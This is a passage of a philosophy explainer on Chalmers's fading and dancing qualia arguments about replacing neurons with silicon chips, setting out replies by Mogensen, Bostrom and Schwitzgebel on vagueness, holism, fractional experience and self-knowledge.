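| **Present or absent, with no weak forms** | Vivid experience stops suddenly | The laws of nature would have an abrupt break |
| **Present or absent, but its intensity can fall to zero** | Colours and sounds get weaker until they are gone | Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience |
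| **Sometimes neither clearly present nor clearly absent** | For some systems, there is no fact about whether they have the vivid experience | Neither objection applies directly |
| **Able to shrink in amount without changing in quality** | There is less and less of the same vivid experience | Neither objection applies directly |

Someone who believes that experience is all-or-nothing doesn't have to accept a sudden loss of vivid colours, because experience could fade gradually and still be definitely present until none was left. The drawback is that Joe would be mistaken about his experience, and his mistakes would be far larger than the small mistakes about colour that the row of painted patches makes easy to accept.

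Others defend sudden loss. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, question the assumption that abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. According to Mogensen, they imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L rises and falls with the number of active neurons. If experience starts out vivid and L slowly falls, H settles at 1 when L is 0 and at about 0.77 when L is −0.24. Once L drops below −0.25, H can settle only at zero.

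Chalmers anticipated examples of this kind and replied that the underlying dependence is still continuous, so there will be intermediate cases, which leads back to fading. But two nearly identical systems could settle at very different levels even if the laws are continuous, as with the two-state network that might make a faint sight appear suddenly. Chalmers's claim that continuous changes can never add up to a discontinuous one is therefore too strong for the states that systems settle into.

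More seriously, nobody has given a reason to think vividness behaves as the equation describes. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so any feedback between neurons that keeps a sight "on" would continue as before. H would have to depend on something that changes with the material but never affects the brain's signals.

### When does a brain stop being a brain?

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, looks for an alternative to both fading and sudden loss. He considers a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity in nerve tissue, just as water is H₂O rather than just any clear, drinkable liquid. He tries to show only that Chalmers's argument doesn't refute this theory, not that the theory is true.

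His reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries. He compares replacing neurons to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is definitely never a bronze of anyone else.

Similarly, Joe's pattern of activity is the same as the original person's, and the only thing that becomes unclear is whether it still counts as brain activity. For systems partway through the replacement, there is no fact about whether they have the original vivid experience, but they definitely don't have a different one, so Joe never sees pale pink.

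Joe may still wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen points out that Robot would make a similar mistake if it felt nothing, and that Chalmers's claim about accurate self-knowledge concerns conscious beings. Chalmers bases this claim on observation, and nobody has observed an undisputed borderline case. This is a good answer to the argument as Chalmers states it, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks borderline cases of experience are impossible.

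Mogensen also needs an assumption about how the parts of an experience are related. If the surgeons replaced all the neurons for vision first, one might expect Joe to still feel his headache and hear the crowd but lose his sight, while insisting that he could see the uniforms. That would bring back the massive error that Mogensen wanted to avoid.

His answer is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the neurons for hearing contribute to an experience of sound only as part of a pattern that spans the brain, and in Joe that pattern still includes visual information. Joe both sees and hears if the whole pattern counts as brain activity, and does neither if it doesn't. If the pattern is a borderline case, there is no fact about whether he sees or hears. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex, by contrast,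 can hear but not see, because their brain-wide pattern is still clearly brain activity but contains no visual information.

This makes the theory consistent, but it has the strange result that replacing enough neurons elsewhere could end a person's experience of sound even if every neuron that processes sound were still in place. Global workspace theory makes this result less surprising, since it also ties experience to activity across the brain. Victor Lamme's theory counts against the result, because in that theory local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience.

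Mogensen replies that Lamme's theory is a problem for Chalmers too. If experience can occur locally without being available for report, then even a healthy person might misjudge some of their own experiences. Chalmers himself accepts a form of holism, so he can't easily object to that part of the reply. Mogensen acknowledges that someone else might reject holism for reasons unrelated to Lamme's theory.

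### Does anything still fade?

Mogensen allows that statements can be true to a degree. Suppose three equally reasonable definitions of brain activity require at least 40, 50 and 60 per cent of a system, respectively, to consist of neurons.

| Neurons in the system | Counts at 40%? | Counts at 50%? | Counts at 60%? | How true it is that the vivid experience occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully |
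| 55% | Yes | Yes | No | Two-thirds |
| 45% | Yes | No | No | One-third |
| 30% | No | No | No | Not at all |

Mogensen accepts that in one sense consciousness degrades gradually along this series, but the uniforms never look paler to anyone. He therefore avoids the kind of fading that Chalmers finds implausible.

Each definition still draws an exact line somewhere, so on every definition some system has the vivid experience and the next has none. The version of this approach that Mogensen discusses therefore implies that there is such a pair, although it isn't true of any particular pair that it is the one. He recognises that this may look like sudden loss after all. Philosophers who think vague words have exact but undiscoverable boundaries face the same problem more directly.

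He has another reply for them. He imagines writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left to read. An experience might likewise represent bright colours until whatever carries the representation is gone. People who try to examine their experience of a blue sky usually end up attending to the blue of the sky, so they might not notice the carrier deteriorating.

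Here Mogensen accepts that vivid experience can disappear suddenly, and argues only that this needn't be mysterious. The pencil analogy doesn't fully support him. Faint writing stops describing the socks because it no longer works as writing, but Joe's circuits work perfectly throughout. Mogensen allows that an unconscious state with similar content might take over when the experience ends. In that case Joe would still represent bright colours, but no longer consciously, and the analogy doesn't help to explain that change. Mogensen's reply is more convincing if there are borderline cases of experience.

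### Less than one mind

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) describes another way for experience to dwindle without the colours becoming pale. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain. So the amount of an experience can double without any change in what it is like. Bostrom then asks whether there can also be a fraction of an experience.

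He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines building it from unreliable parts. Each of his AND-gates, the circuits that compute "and", gives the correct output only 99 per cent of the time. The chance of getting 1,000 such steps right in a row is about 1 in 23,000. Suppose that on one run every gate happens to give the correct output.

Whether the computer really ran the program depends on why the gates are unreliable. Each gate might contain a dependable mechanism that a random device sometimes disables. If the device happened to disable none of these mechanisms, the computer ran the program. If it disabled some, and those gates gave the right outputs by accident, the computer only mimicked running the program.

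The difficult case is a gate that is unreliable by nature, with no dependable mechanism inside. Bostrom imagines a continuous range of computers that all happen to go through the same steps. At one end, the gates are perfectly reliable and the computer runs the program. At the other end, the gates' outputs have nothing to do with their inputs, and the computer doesn't run the program. Bostrom thinks it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability could remove the whole experience. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, because all the gates in each computer are equally unreliable.

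He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same. A computer in the middle might have 0.85 of a mind. If the amount of a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, it would hurt just as much. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a pain instead of two.

Alternatively, there may be no fact about whether the lucky computer ran the program. Bostrom suggests that fractions could then describe more precisely the cases that the ordinary idea of a mind leaves unsettled. These fractions would still differ from Mogensen's degrees of truth. Mogensen notes in an earlier draft, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), that "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. In *Counting Subjects* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Nelson also defend the possibility of cases between zero conscious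 subjects and one, and they list Bostrom's view as similar to theirs.

If the amount of Joe's experience shrank while its quality stayed the same, as Bostrom describes, Joe would be right that the red was dazzling. Mogensen objects that a vivid experience would still disappear suddenly at the last step. Bostrom could reply that the amount approaches zero smoothly, so the last step removes almost nothing.

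A larger gap is that Bostrom bases fractional experience on unreliability, but Chalmers's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace. Bostrom assumes that running the right program is enough for experience, so Robot would have a full experience on his account. Someone who thinks silicon is the wrong material could use the idea of fractional amounts, but would need a different reason for the amount to fall. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's principle, and says the principle may well be plausible on other grounds.

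### An apple that changes colour

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from the original person's, with blue in place of red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because the systems in between could have experiences between red and blue that were just as intense and just as finely distinguished. Those systems wouldn't be badly wrong about what they experience. Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument, which concerns a change in the quality of experience rather than its loss.

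He compares systems at intervals of a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. Suppose surgeons take the silicon circuit that makes the difference and install it next to the matching neurons in the other system's head, with a switch between the two. Each time someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple changes from red to blue or back again. But both circuits do the same job, so the person notices nothing, even when paying full attention.

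Chalmers thinks this is extremely implausible. If it could happen, the colours people experience might be changing all the time as the molecules in their brains change, without anyone noticing. He allows that a switch between two very similar dark reds could go unnoticed. In 1995 he thought this argument was stronger than the one about Joe, but Mogensen reports that he has since reversed his view.

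The argument assumes that people can notice large changes in their own experiences. It doesn't depend on whether the presence of experience is graded, because the person is clearly conscious throughout. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) challenges that assumption with a deliberately simple model, in which a module at the front of the brain examines experience using signals from the visual areas at the back. If the experience changes at the back but the signals stay the same, the module won't detect the change, however carefully the person looks at the apple.
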